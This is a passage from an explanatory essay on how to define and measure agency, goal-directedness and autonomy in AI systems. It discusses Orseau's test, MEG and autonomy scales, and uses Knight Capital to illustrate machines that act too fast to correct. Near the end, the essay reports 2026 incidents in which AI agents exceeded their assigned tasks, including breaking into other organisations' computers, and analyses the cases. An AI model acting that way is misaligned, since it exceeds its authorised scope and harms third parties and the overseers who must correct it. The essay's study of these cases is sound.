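P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{A}{A + D},
$$

where $A$ is the probability that the agent hypotheses, averaged by their prior weights, gave to the observed actions, and $D$ is the same for the device hypotheses.

One experiment applied this test to a triangle that moves around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters chose the triangle's paths themselves. Under a device hypothesis, each move could depend only on the type of cell in front of the triangle and its last move. This still allows about $10^{14}$ rules, not counting those that involve chance. Under an agent hypothesis, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes.

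| Path | Probability of agent |
|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Below 0.001 |
| Straight to a balloon | 0.999 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Above 0.999 |
| Along the walls, turning when blocked | Below 0.001 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | Above 0.999 |
| At random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

The 66-step path counts as an agent's despite its detours because that balloon was hard to reach. A rule for turning at walls predicts the path of the triangle following the walls much better than a goal does, though one might say the triangle "wants" to avoid them. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only if the agent hypotheses allow the goal to change. Otherwise, the device hypotheses predict it better.

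Neither the agent hypotheses nor the device hypotheses predicted the random path well, and giving each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 would have done better than both. The method can't conclude that something is neither an agent nor a device, so a probability of 0.92 for "device" means only that the device hypotheses did slightly less badly.

Orseau and colleagues think that a thermostat, already a borderline case for the intentional stance, is about as simple to describe by its rule as by its goal. They contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network chooses moves without looking ahead, so it is entirely reactive. Describing the network as a device would require a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its play well.

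This comparison depends on how one penalises complicated hypotheses. If only length is penalised, a device hypothesis can include a program that works out what an agent would do, so describing an agent as a device adds only a limited penalty. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising computing time as well. But this might penalise devices so much that everything looked like an agent, so they also suggest an extra penalty for agents. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective, and they call the definition "relative" in their title.

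### Ten steps to the left

A small example shows why it helps to intervene. Something on a line takes ten steps to the left, towards a target. The agent hypothesis is that it wants to reach the target and steps the right way with probability 0.9. The device hypothesis gives a weight of 1/4 to "always steps left" and 3/4 to "steps at random". So

$$
\begin{aligned}
A &= 0.9^{10} \approx 0.349, \\
D &= \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.251,
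\end{aligned}
$$

and if the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the probability of an agent is $0.349 / (0.349 + 0.251) \approx 0.58$.

Now suppose that an experimenter can move the target to the right before the eleventh step:

| Target | Eleventh step | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the left | Left | 0.56 |
| Moves to the right | Left | 0.12 |
| Moves to the right | Right | 0.999 |

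While the target stays on the left, both hypotheses predict another step to the left, so seeing one tells us little. Even if agents never made mistakes, the probability that the system is an agent would level off at about 0.8, however many steps to the left we watched. Once the target moves to the right, the agent hypothesis predicts a step to the right, while the device hypothesis still predicts a step to the left with near certainty.

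An experimenter isn't necessary, because the target might move by itself. A mistaken step to the right while the target was still on the left would also be strong evidence, because it would rule out "always steps left". But an experimenter doesn't have to wait for such events and can choose a situation in which the hypotheses predict different steps.

The exact probabilities depend on the priors. If "always steps left" had a weight of only 1/100 within the device hypothesis, the probability of an agent would be 0.97 after ten steps, and still 0.77 after the target moved and the mover stepped left. A second such step would lower it to 0.25.

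Moving the target doesn't rule out every device either, because a mover with the fixed rule "step towards the target" would follow it, much as a thermostat responds to the weather. One could test for such a rule by swapping the controls, so that trying to step left moves the mover right. A mover that chose its steps for their effects would learn to reverse them, while one with the fixed rule would keep moving away from the target and fail the test, as the rewired thermostat does.

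### A lookup table, and a learner that has stopped learning

In principle, a device could pass this test by following a long enough fixed rule, because the test measures the device's behavior and not how the device produces it. Imagine a thermostat that consists only of a table listing whether to switch on for every possible history of temperature readings. Most entries match the ordinary rule, but they are reversed for histories in which the room got colder each time the thermostat switched on. If the thermostat could distinguish ten temperatures and took a reading every minute, it would need $10^{60}$ entries for histories one hour long, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

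If this thermostat were rewired in a way its table covers, it would soon correct itself. Whether it counts as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition depends on whether its policy means the relation between the current temperature and the switch, which changes, or the whole table, which doesn't. The same question arises for a thermostat that really learns, since its learning procedure can be a fixed rule. Abel and colleagues make the general point that we can call a policy adaptive because its output changes with its input, or fixed because the same input always produces the same output.

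The table more clearly counts as an agent if we include where it came from, since whoever filled it in presumably did so to keep rooms comfortable. By Orseau and colleagues' method, it would probably count as an agent even without its history, because its goal, like that of AlphaGo's policy network, is much shorter to describe than its rule. Neither test can distinguish the table from a learner that behaves identically in every situation. Counting only the learner as an agent would require a test that examines how the two work internally.

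The opposite case is much more common. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and engineers often stop the learning before they put the program to use. Kenton and colleagues say that the training process is an agent but the resulting policy generally isn't, because it won't adapt if its actions start having different effects. A policy might still adapt, though, if it takes its own recent successes and failures as input.

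Orseau and colleagues' method may give a different result, because switching off a program's learning doesn't change what it has already done. If the program learned to reach a target on the left, it will keep reaching that target, and a goal may still be the best explanation. But if the target moves and the program keeps going left, the probability that it is an agent falls, as in the example. So the method is useful for predicting what a system will do in familiar conditions, but before moving the system somewhere new, it is more important to know whether it would adapt.

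### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test has only two possible results, but a mouse can pursue cheese more or less consistently. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random.

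To avoid assuming that the system is perfectly competent, they consider a policy for every level of competence, each as random as that level allows. For a single decision, the probability of action $d$ in situation $s$ is

$$
\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}},
$$

where $U$ is how well the outcome satisfies the goal. If $\beta$ is 0, the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the best action becomes almost certain. The score uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the behaviour best:

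$$
\text{MEG} = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right],
$$

where $n$ is the number of available actions.

In the simplest example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The mouse's score is then $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + \ln 2 \approx 0.19$. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

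MEG compares a goal only with random behaviour, not with a fixed rule. A device that always steps left gets the maximum score if the target is always on the left, but scores 0 if the target is on the right half the time. So MEG, too, can separate an agent from a fixed routine only if the environment varies.

MEG also gives the maximum score to a system that always does the worst thing for a goal. The rewired thermostat switches the cooler on when the room is too cold and off when it is too hot, which is the wrong choice each time. If we treat each choice as a separate decision, the thermostat scores 0.69 both before and after the rewiring. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to systems that do worse than chance. The rewired thermostat would then score −0.69, which would distinguish it from the original.

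"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG on a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The agent's score fell almost to 0 as its moves became more random. Another experiment compared policies optimal for goals of different sizes. The score was 37.8 when the goal was a single square but 18.9 when it was four squares, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. When policies were instead scored against the goal that best explained their behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, since the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares.

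MacDermott and colleagues criticise Kenton and colleagues for not defining what makes a variable a mechanism. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if the diagram includes mechanism variables, but the example can also be drawn without them. This is a problem for anyone working from a diagram alone, but less of one for an experimenter, who can change the ice whether or not it is drawn.

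MEG has the opposite weakness. It describes behaviour only in the situations a system encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads to different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying MEG to behaviour under interventions might fix this, which would combine the two approaches.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

MEG also depends on which variables one considers. If the goal can be any preference about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative.

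Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem with their own test. Suppose someone draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct readings. With all three variables in the model, their procedure identifies the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it omits the readings, the goal becomes producing a certain kind of thermometer. They think each answer is reasonable in its own context.

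Abel and colleagues extend this point to everything they think an agent needs. A boundary, a source of action and a meaningful goal all depend on an observer's choices, and so does adaptation, because someone has to decide which changes count as adapting. They call this set of choices a "reference frame" and conclude that whether a system is an agent always depends on one.

They support the point about goals with a well-known result about inferring rewards from behaviour. If every outcome were equally rewarding, any behaviour would be optimal, so any system's behaviour is consistent with its having no preference among outcomes.

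The argument is convincing as far as it goes, though Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined reference frames mathematically or proved their claim. They also call the choices arbitrary, but having several options doesn't make the choice between them arbitrary. Someone deciding whether to leave a rewired thermostat running has a good reason to consider the installed unit separately from its designers. As with boundaries, once someone has fixed the frame, the answer is a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one could choose between frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour.

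*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One of its examples is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. The mouse can't get cheese whatever it does, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. MEG gives the mouse a score of 0, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that any other behavior would also score 0. This is a reason to treat the score as a measure of evidence, which MacDermott and colleagues already recommend. An experimenter could get more evidence by putting cheese in the maze.

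Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat. Swapping the cheese for bread would help distinguish some of these goals, but there are always more specific ones. Interventions can therefore rule out many goals but never leave exactly one. Rajcic and Søgaard also note that if two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become impractical.

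Looking inside a system might avoid some of these problems. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Xu and Rivera point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only on small grids, and they look for goal-directedness inside the policy itself. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, this involves training a classifier to distinguish networks trained on different kinds of objective, one of which is supposed to produce goal-directedness. This could in principle distinguish a learner from a lookup table that behaves identically. But researchers have to decide which networks to use as examples of goal-directedness, so the method still needs a frame.

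Other recent work is also divided over how much to rely on an observer. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) draws on Kenton and colleagues' account to define "functional agency", which requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, have a model of their outcomes, and adapt when that model changes. An ordinary thermostat meets at most the first condition. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that accounts based on an outside observer, including Kenton and colleagues', can give different results depending on what level of agency the observer assumes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats agency as a matter of degree. It notes that benchmark performance can be used to track agency without defining a goal or a belief, but that a mathematical definition has to specify more.

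## Does more independence add up to full agency?

Some laboratories combine robots with an AI system that proposes hypotheses, designs experiments to test them and uses the results to propose new ones. Such a laboratory can run for a long time without human feedback. The laboratory and an irrigation timer are both weakly autonomous, but the laboratory does much more on its own. Gradualists would say it is also closer to full agency, because they see weak autonomy as the low end of a scale that leads there. On threshold views, a system has to cross a line to be an agent, and running unattended for longer doesn't bring it any closer to that line.

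### A scale or a line

The scale that Froese and colleagues suggested, from negative feedback to self-production, describes how a system is organised. Formosa and colleagues propose a scale of how far a system directs itself, from the basic machine autonomy of a self-driving car to the full autonomous agency of some mature humans. Full agency requires an agent to be able to set and revise its own goals, reflect critically on its values, and choose from an adequate range of worthwhile options. The last requirement comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined a man stuck in a pit whose only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. That choice is not enough for him to direct his own life.

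Formosa and colleagues put current AI near the bottom of the scale. They compare it to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values on it that it can't critically revise.

Only the lowest part of this scale has much to do with running unattended. A self-driving car that could drive without human input for a year instead of a day would be no better at questioning whether its journeys were worthwhile. Nobody directs the man in the pit either, but he is still far from the top of the scale. So a gradualist can accept that more independence doesn't lead to full agency by itself, while denying that there is a sharp line somewhere along the way.

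Varela's original account of self-production draws a sharp line between systems that produce themselves and systems that don't. A thermostat gets no closer to producing itself by running for another ten years. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) draw the line elsewhere in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, taking humans and higher animals as their clear cases of agents. They think an agent's actions depend on its individual history, its repertoire of ways to interact with its surroundings, and the surroundings themselves. Each action changes these factors and so affects what the agent can do next.

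An agent must also develop new goals while it pursues the ones that evolution or a designer gave it. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open all sorts of other objects. The automated laboratory doesn't meet this condition, because people still prescribe what it works on and how. Single-celled organisms don't meet it either, since their reactions seem to depend on what kind of organism they are and not on what they have learned as individuals, so a bacterium has weak autonomy but not full agency.

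Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want a threshold partly for a practical reason. People rely on machines but trust agents, and they adjust to what they expect agents to do. For example, someone whose cat likes pushing things off tables stops leaving mugs there. If language models only resemble agents in some ways, people should keep safeguards in place. This is a good reason to find out what a system is like before trusting it, but it doesn't show that there is a sharp line. Trust comes in degrees too, since people trust a cat, a child and a surgeon with very different things.

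It is also hard to say what counts as a new goal. For example, nobody told the learning thermostat to begin heating the house at half past five. It got that target from its own record of when the residents turned up the dial. Its designers chose the rule by which it forms such targets, but evolution also gave the capuchin its ability to learn from other monkeys, so having a built-in way of learning doesn't distinguish the two. The capuchin can form a much wider range of goals, but that is a difference of degree. A threshold could still be useful, as an age limit is, but somebody would have to decide how much flexibility to require.

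### Five dimensions

Dung thinks that no single scale is enough, because one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. He describes agency along five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs them. At a higher level, it works out the value of possible outcomes instead of acting from habit.
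- Autonomy: the system functions without intentional intervention from outside.
- Efficacy: the system affects the world without anyone else carrying out the effect.
- Planning: the system makes decisions that depend on one another over time. It must have learned that one outcome can be useful for reaching another.
- Intentionality: the system acts for reasons. Having beliefs and being able to reflect on its reasons would be enough for this.

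Dung distinguishes minimal autonomy, which requires only that a system can start behaving by itself, from high autonomy. A highly autonomous system also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, so it can develop behaviour and goals that its designer didn't intentionally give it. Cats qualify because they gain new preferences over their lives and don't behave in stereotyped ways.

The table applies these criteria to four systems. The ratings of the cat and the game-playing program follow Dung's remarks about animals and programs of these kinds. He doesn't rate timers or thermostats, so those columns extend his account.

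| Dimension | Irrigation timer | Thermostat | Program that learned to play a video game | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None | Arguably minimal | At least minimal | At least minimal |
| Autonomy | None | Minimal | At least minimal | High |
| Efficacy | None | High | Low | High |
| Planning | None | None | At least minimal | At least minimal |
| Intentionality | None | None | None | Probably none |

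The timer opens the valve by itself and waters a real lawn, so its scores for autonomy and efficacy may look odd. Dung accepts that a system without goals might, strictly speaking, act independently and affect the world. But he thinks real independence arguably requires goals to pursue, so he gives a system with no goal-directedness no score on the other dimensions. Weak autonomy doesn't assume this, and without that assumption the timer would match the thermostat on both autonomy and efficacy.

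The thermostat has more efficacy than the game-playing program, because it heats a real room without help and the program acts only in a virtual world. But only the program plans. Which of them has more agency overall depends on how somebody weights the dimensions. Dung still allows that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. In this sense the cat has more agency than the thermostat, but it might not have more than a strong Go program, which may plan further ahead.

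On Dung's account, a system must be minimally goal-directed to be an agent at all, but above that threshold it can be more or less of an agent in many ways. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require every agent to be able to form new goals, while Dung places this ability at the higher level of one dimension of agency. On both accounts, a cat can form new goals and an ordinary thermostat can't, but the accounts differ on whether something needs this ability to count as an agent.

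Dung's higher level of autonomy seems not to fit the rest of his account, because it refers to the designer's intentions, while he wants agency not to depend on whether a system came from evolution, design or something else. Suppose two identical robots both learn to rest in warm places, but the first robot's designer intended this and the second's never thought of it. As worded, Dung's criterion counts the habit towards the second robot's autonomy but not the first's. Measuring only how much each robot learns would avoid the problem.

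Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, also object to ranking systems by how much they can do without human intervention. A robot's autonomy, like its neglect time, can depend on its surroundings. A robot might navigate by itself but still need people to set its goals. Wilson and colleagues think agency requires more than autonomy and goal-directedness. An agent's actions must come from its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and be explainable in those terms.

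Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, where it can find cheese or get a shock. The agent can go left, go right or first visit a cue. They varied the structure of the agent's model of the maze and used empowerment to distinguish zero, intermediate and high agency. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next.

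To see how empowerment works, suppose that one arm of the maze contains cheese, the other gives a shock, and the agent considers both arrangements equally likely. It expects the same odds of cheese or a shock whichever way it turns, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If the cue then shows that the cheese is on the left, the agent knows that turning left will bring cheese and turning right a shock, so its empowerment rises to 1 bit. The cue makes it more of an agent by this measure, but no more independent, since nobody steers it before or after it sees the cue.

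### How much the user does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to work without its user, and treats agency as something developers can adjust separately. Agency is the capacity to form an intention, in a broad sense, and carry it out, so a system's agency depends partly on its tools.

An agent can have high autonomy and low agency, or the reverse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which might run continuously in the background of an application, processing huge numbers of calculations without supervision. Another year without supervision wouldn't give it any new abilities. An agent with many tools that often asks its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Even if it needed permission for every step, it would still have the abilities its tools give it.

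The framework has five levels, each named after the user's role. The example for every level uses the same model, tools and request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent helps on request or suggests things like search terms |
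| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to take a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

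An agent that needs permission for every action would be near the bottom of this scale. Level 4 is higher because the agent makes most decisions itself and needs approval for only a few.

To find an agent's level of autonomy, the paper proposes testing it first without a user and then with more and more help until it succeeds often enough. The amount of help it needed determines its level. Like fulfilment, this test measures self-sufficiency, which may differ from how much the agent's designers let the user do. A background agent that often gets its sums wrong would fail the first round and receive a lower level, even if its user had no way to intervene.

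*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* has a different scale, which it adapts from the car industry's levels of driving automation:

- A.0: the system can act only as its principal (the person or people directing it) dictates.
- A.1: it automates a single task.
- A.2: it automates a range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take control.
- A.3: it performs most tasks independently but needs input for critical decisions.
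- A.4: it performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances.
- A.5: it performs all tasks without oversight.

A system's level on this scale depends on both how many of the tasks it can perform and how much the principal does. The calculator agent would presumably be at A.1 because it automates one task, but a scale based only on the user's role would put it near the top. So saying that a system has "high autonomy" means little without specifying the scale.

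The same paper also rates AI systems on efficacy, goal complexity, and generality, which is the range of tasks they can do. It gives AlphaGo an autonomy rating of A.3, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, when Claude can use tools. But on scales from 0 to 5, AlphaGo gets 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality, while Claude gets 4 and 3. ChatGPT-3.5 is lower than AlphaGo on autonomy, at A.2, but higher on the other three dimensions. Although these ratings are judgements rather than measurements, they support Dung's view that a single ranking would lose important information.

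*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, makes autonomy depend on authority instead. A mandate is a revocable authorisation to act on someone's behalf, and an agent is autonomous if nobody holds one over it. A coding agent that completes a task for a developer has a mandate, so it is "delegated" however long it works unattended. A program that learns a game by playing against itself has none, so it is autonomous. Ownership, meaning who keeps the program running and can shut it down, is a separate question, so an autonomous program may have an owner who switches it off every night.

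Weak autonomy doesn't depend on a mandate. If the developer revokes the coding agent's mandate but the agent keeps running and nobody else takes over, the agent becomes autonomous under the proposal's definition, although nothing inside it has changed and its next action may be the same. The distinction helps identify whom an agent answers to, but it doesn't show whether the agent has goals of its own.

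### Language-model agents in 2026

Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that there is still no standard definition of an AI agent. They quote OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's description emphasises that the language model controls how it accomplishes tasks. Both descriptions concern control over how a task is done, and neither requires the system to choose its own task. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy and goal-directed behaviour as separate dimensions.

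Some descriptions of language models have dated quickly. In about 2023, Dung remarked that ChatGPT starts acting only when someone prompts it, which fits a chatbot that gives one reply and stops. In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil wrote that agents built on language models still needed an initial prompt, but that some then completed their tasks with little or no human intervention. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, from September 2026, describes agents that call tools, revise their plans, check their progress and continue until they judge the task complete. An outside trigger usually still starts them, but it can be a schedule or an event instead of a person's request.

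A language-model agent scheduled to start every morning is in the same position as the payroll program that calls itself. Some language-model systems therefore now act without a person prompting them, though many still act only when prompted.

The 2026 paper argues that an agent should also be able to judge whether anything needs doing at all, which it calls the activation problem. For example, a personal assistant might notice a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. Normally the warning should come first, but the messages should take priority if they say that a child is on the way to hospital. A fixed rule for each type of alert wouldn't get this right, and the paper says that current agents' abilities don't by themselves solve the problem. But an assistant that followed such rules would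 still be weakly autonomous.

Dung also said that language models lack efficacy, at least "when not augmented in some way". Tools augment them, because a model that can run code or operate a browser doesn't need a person to carry out its suggestions. A current agent that has tools and runs on a schedule therefore plausibly reaches at least the minimal level on Dung's first three dimensions. If it has learned to take steps that are useful only for what they make possible later, it reaches the minimal level of planning too. It is much less clear whether it acts for reasons or develops goals that its designers didn't give it.

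Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's assessment of two systems from 2023 shows that the last question has little to do with running unattended. In one system, language models controlled characters in a simulated town, and each character made plans based on its own past experiences. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think the characters fit their model of an agent within the simulation, though the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memories or made up events. The other system, Coscientist, searched the web and carried out a chemical reaction in a real laboratory. It needed little human help after its first instruction, but they consider it more like a tool because people had prepared it for a particular kind of task. Both systems could run without step-by-step direction, but only the characters had an individual history that shaped their plans.

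Formosa and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that language models can't learn from experience in real time and remain within the limits of their training. This objection is weaker for agents that save notes or new skills and use them later. They also object that people impose a system's values through training and the system can't critically revise them. Having a good memory doesn't weaken this second objection. It would rule out strong autonomy, but whether it rules out agency depends on whether agents need to be able to question their goals.

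Progress on long tasks doesn't by itself show growing independence, though people sometimes take it as evidence. The research organisation METR reports a "time horizon" for AI models, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a model with a time horizon of four hours might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, and we can't infer from the figure whether it could run unattended for a day. The irrigation timer runs unattended all summer but can't do any of these tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* discusses this kind of measure as a way to estimate the complexity of a system's goals, which it treats separately from autonomy.

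In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents went beyond the scope of their assigned tasks, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computer systems. The agents selected consequential actions that nobody had chosen for them, but this doesn't show that they had goals of their own. An agent might break into a computer only because doing so helps it complete the task that somebody gave it.

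One could test this safely in a simulation by making the break-in useless for the task and letting the agent find that out. If the agent then stopped breaking in, it had probably been doing so for the task. If it continued, it might want something else, or it might just be repeating what had worked before. Means can also turn into goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil mention octopuses that have learned to hunt with certain fish, and suggest that the octopuses might then look for such fish the next time they hunt. Similarly, if an agent broke into a computer to finish a task and later began looking for other computers to break into during unrelated work, the later behavior would be better evidence of a new goal than the original break-in.

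## How can a system with no goals of its own have large effects?

How much a system affects the world depends mainly on what it is connected to and how long it runs before somebody corrects it. An irrigation timer connected to a garden valve waters a lawn. If the same timer were connected to the gates of a dam, it could flood a valley every morning, even though its internal workings would be unchanged and it would be no closer to being an agent. If we set aside Dung's assumption that efficacy requires goals, the timer connected to the dam has high efficacy.

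Goals can make a system harder to stop. A system that adapts to reach its goal might find a way round an obstacle, whereas a timer stops when someone unplugs it. So the danger from a system without goals comes mostly from what it does before someone stops it.

### Machines that are too fast to correct

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked a common reason for not worrying about machines. Many people believed that nothing could come out of a machine that nobody had put into it, and concluded that people could always step in and change what it did. Wiener's argument against this conclusion goes roughly as follows:

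1. Machines do many tasks much faster than people, even when they are no more intelligent.
2. People may therefore not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished.
3. To prevent a disaster, people have to understand the machine in time to act.
4. So people can have the power to correct a machine and still be unable to use it.

Wiener's simplest example is a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall. The brakes work, but the information comes too late. He compares this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles can be sound but don't send back information about the body's position, so the patient can't stand up. An operator who has a stop button but doesn't know when to press it has a similar problem.

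A machine can be slow by the standards of a computer and still act too fast for its owner to correct it in time. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The factory makes bottles at an ordinary speed, but news about sales reaches the owner even more slowly. Wiener thinks similar problems arise whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

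He concludes that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". That purpose belongs to the people who use the machine, so the factory doesn't need a goal of its own to make bottles.

Wiener also claimed that machines could be original, citing a program that learned to beat its own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal later that year. He argued that a machine has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in, except when it malfunctions. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer chose. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".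 Years later, in comments on Wiener's work, he still wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel's reply doesn't answer the argument about speed, because that argument doesn't require a machine to have a will or to be original. The reply is a good one only to the worry that machines will develop wills of their own. A program that does exactly what it was told to do can still do it a million times before anyone realises that the instruction was wrong. Samuel could answer that programmers should build in limits beforehand, which is good advice, but he would then be accepting Wiener's point that correcting the machine afterwards may not work.

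### Estimating the effect before correction

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much a system can do before someone stops it:

$$
\text{effect before correction} = \text{rate of operations} \times \text{effect of each} \times \text{time to notice and stop}.
$$

A system with no goals can have large effects by repeating an action until someone intervenes. Suppose the hose has come off an irrigation timer's valve, so that 300 litres of water run into the street each morning. If the owner is away for 14 days, $300 \times 14 = 4{,}200$ litres are lost. A computer that makes 1,000 mistakes a second, each costing one cent, wastes \$600 in a minute and \$36,000 in an hour.

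The time in the formula includes noticing that something is wrong, working out what is causing it, and stopping it. A stop button shortens only the last step. If the computer's operators take an hour to find the cause, a button that works in one second instead of ten saves \$90 out of \$36,000.

The formula is only a first approximation. It assumes that the system works at a steady rate, that every operation has the same effect, and that the effects end when the system stops. It also assumes that attempts to stop the system don't make things worse.

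### Speed: Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than \$460 million because of an error in its automated order router, SMARS. These details come from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings.

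SMARS received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and sent out smaller "child" orders to fill them. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. While Knight used Power Peg, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

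In July 2012 Knight installed new code to prepare for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of SMARS's eight servers but missed the last one, and Knight had no procedure requiring anyone to check. When the programme began on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg.

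All of this was prearranged, though nobody had intended this combination of rules. Without the counter, Power Peg had no feedback about whether it had already filled an order. Knight had accidentally turned it from a closed-loop controller into an open-loop one. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

From only 212 parent orders, SMARS produced over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Spreading the eventual loss evenly over the trades gives

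$$
1{,}480 \text{ trades per second} \times \$115 \text{ per trade} \times 2{,}700 \text{ seconds} \approx \$460 \text{ million},
$$

or about \$10 million a minute. The average trade was for roughly 100 shares, so a loss of \$115 per trade isn't remarkable. The total was so large because of the other two factors.

Knight could have noticed the problem before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived.

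Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw huge positions building up in one of Knight's accounts. They couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from, because the account combined several sources. Their monitoring tool didn't show the limits for each account and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so SMARS kept trading while the technology team looked for the cause.

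The team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, but incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. This direct outside intervention increased the rate of mistakes.

An automatic limit could have worked much faster. Knight had set a \$2 million limit on the account but hadn't connected it to anything that would stop orders. The final positions came to about \$6.65 billion, counting both the shares Knight owned and the shares it owed. On average they grew by nearly \$2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped SMARS within about a second. Even a limit 100 times higher would have stopped it in under 90 seconds.

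The trades also gave some other people worse prices and some better ones. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during the period and the price moved by more than 10%.

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine unless people put it in is true of SMARS. People wrote Power Peg, moved its counter, reused its flag and missed a server. But none of them had in mind everything they had put in over nine years, and on the day SMARS failed, they couldn't work out the cause in time.

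### Interaction: the Flash Crash

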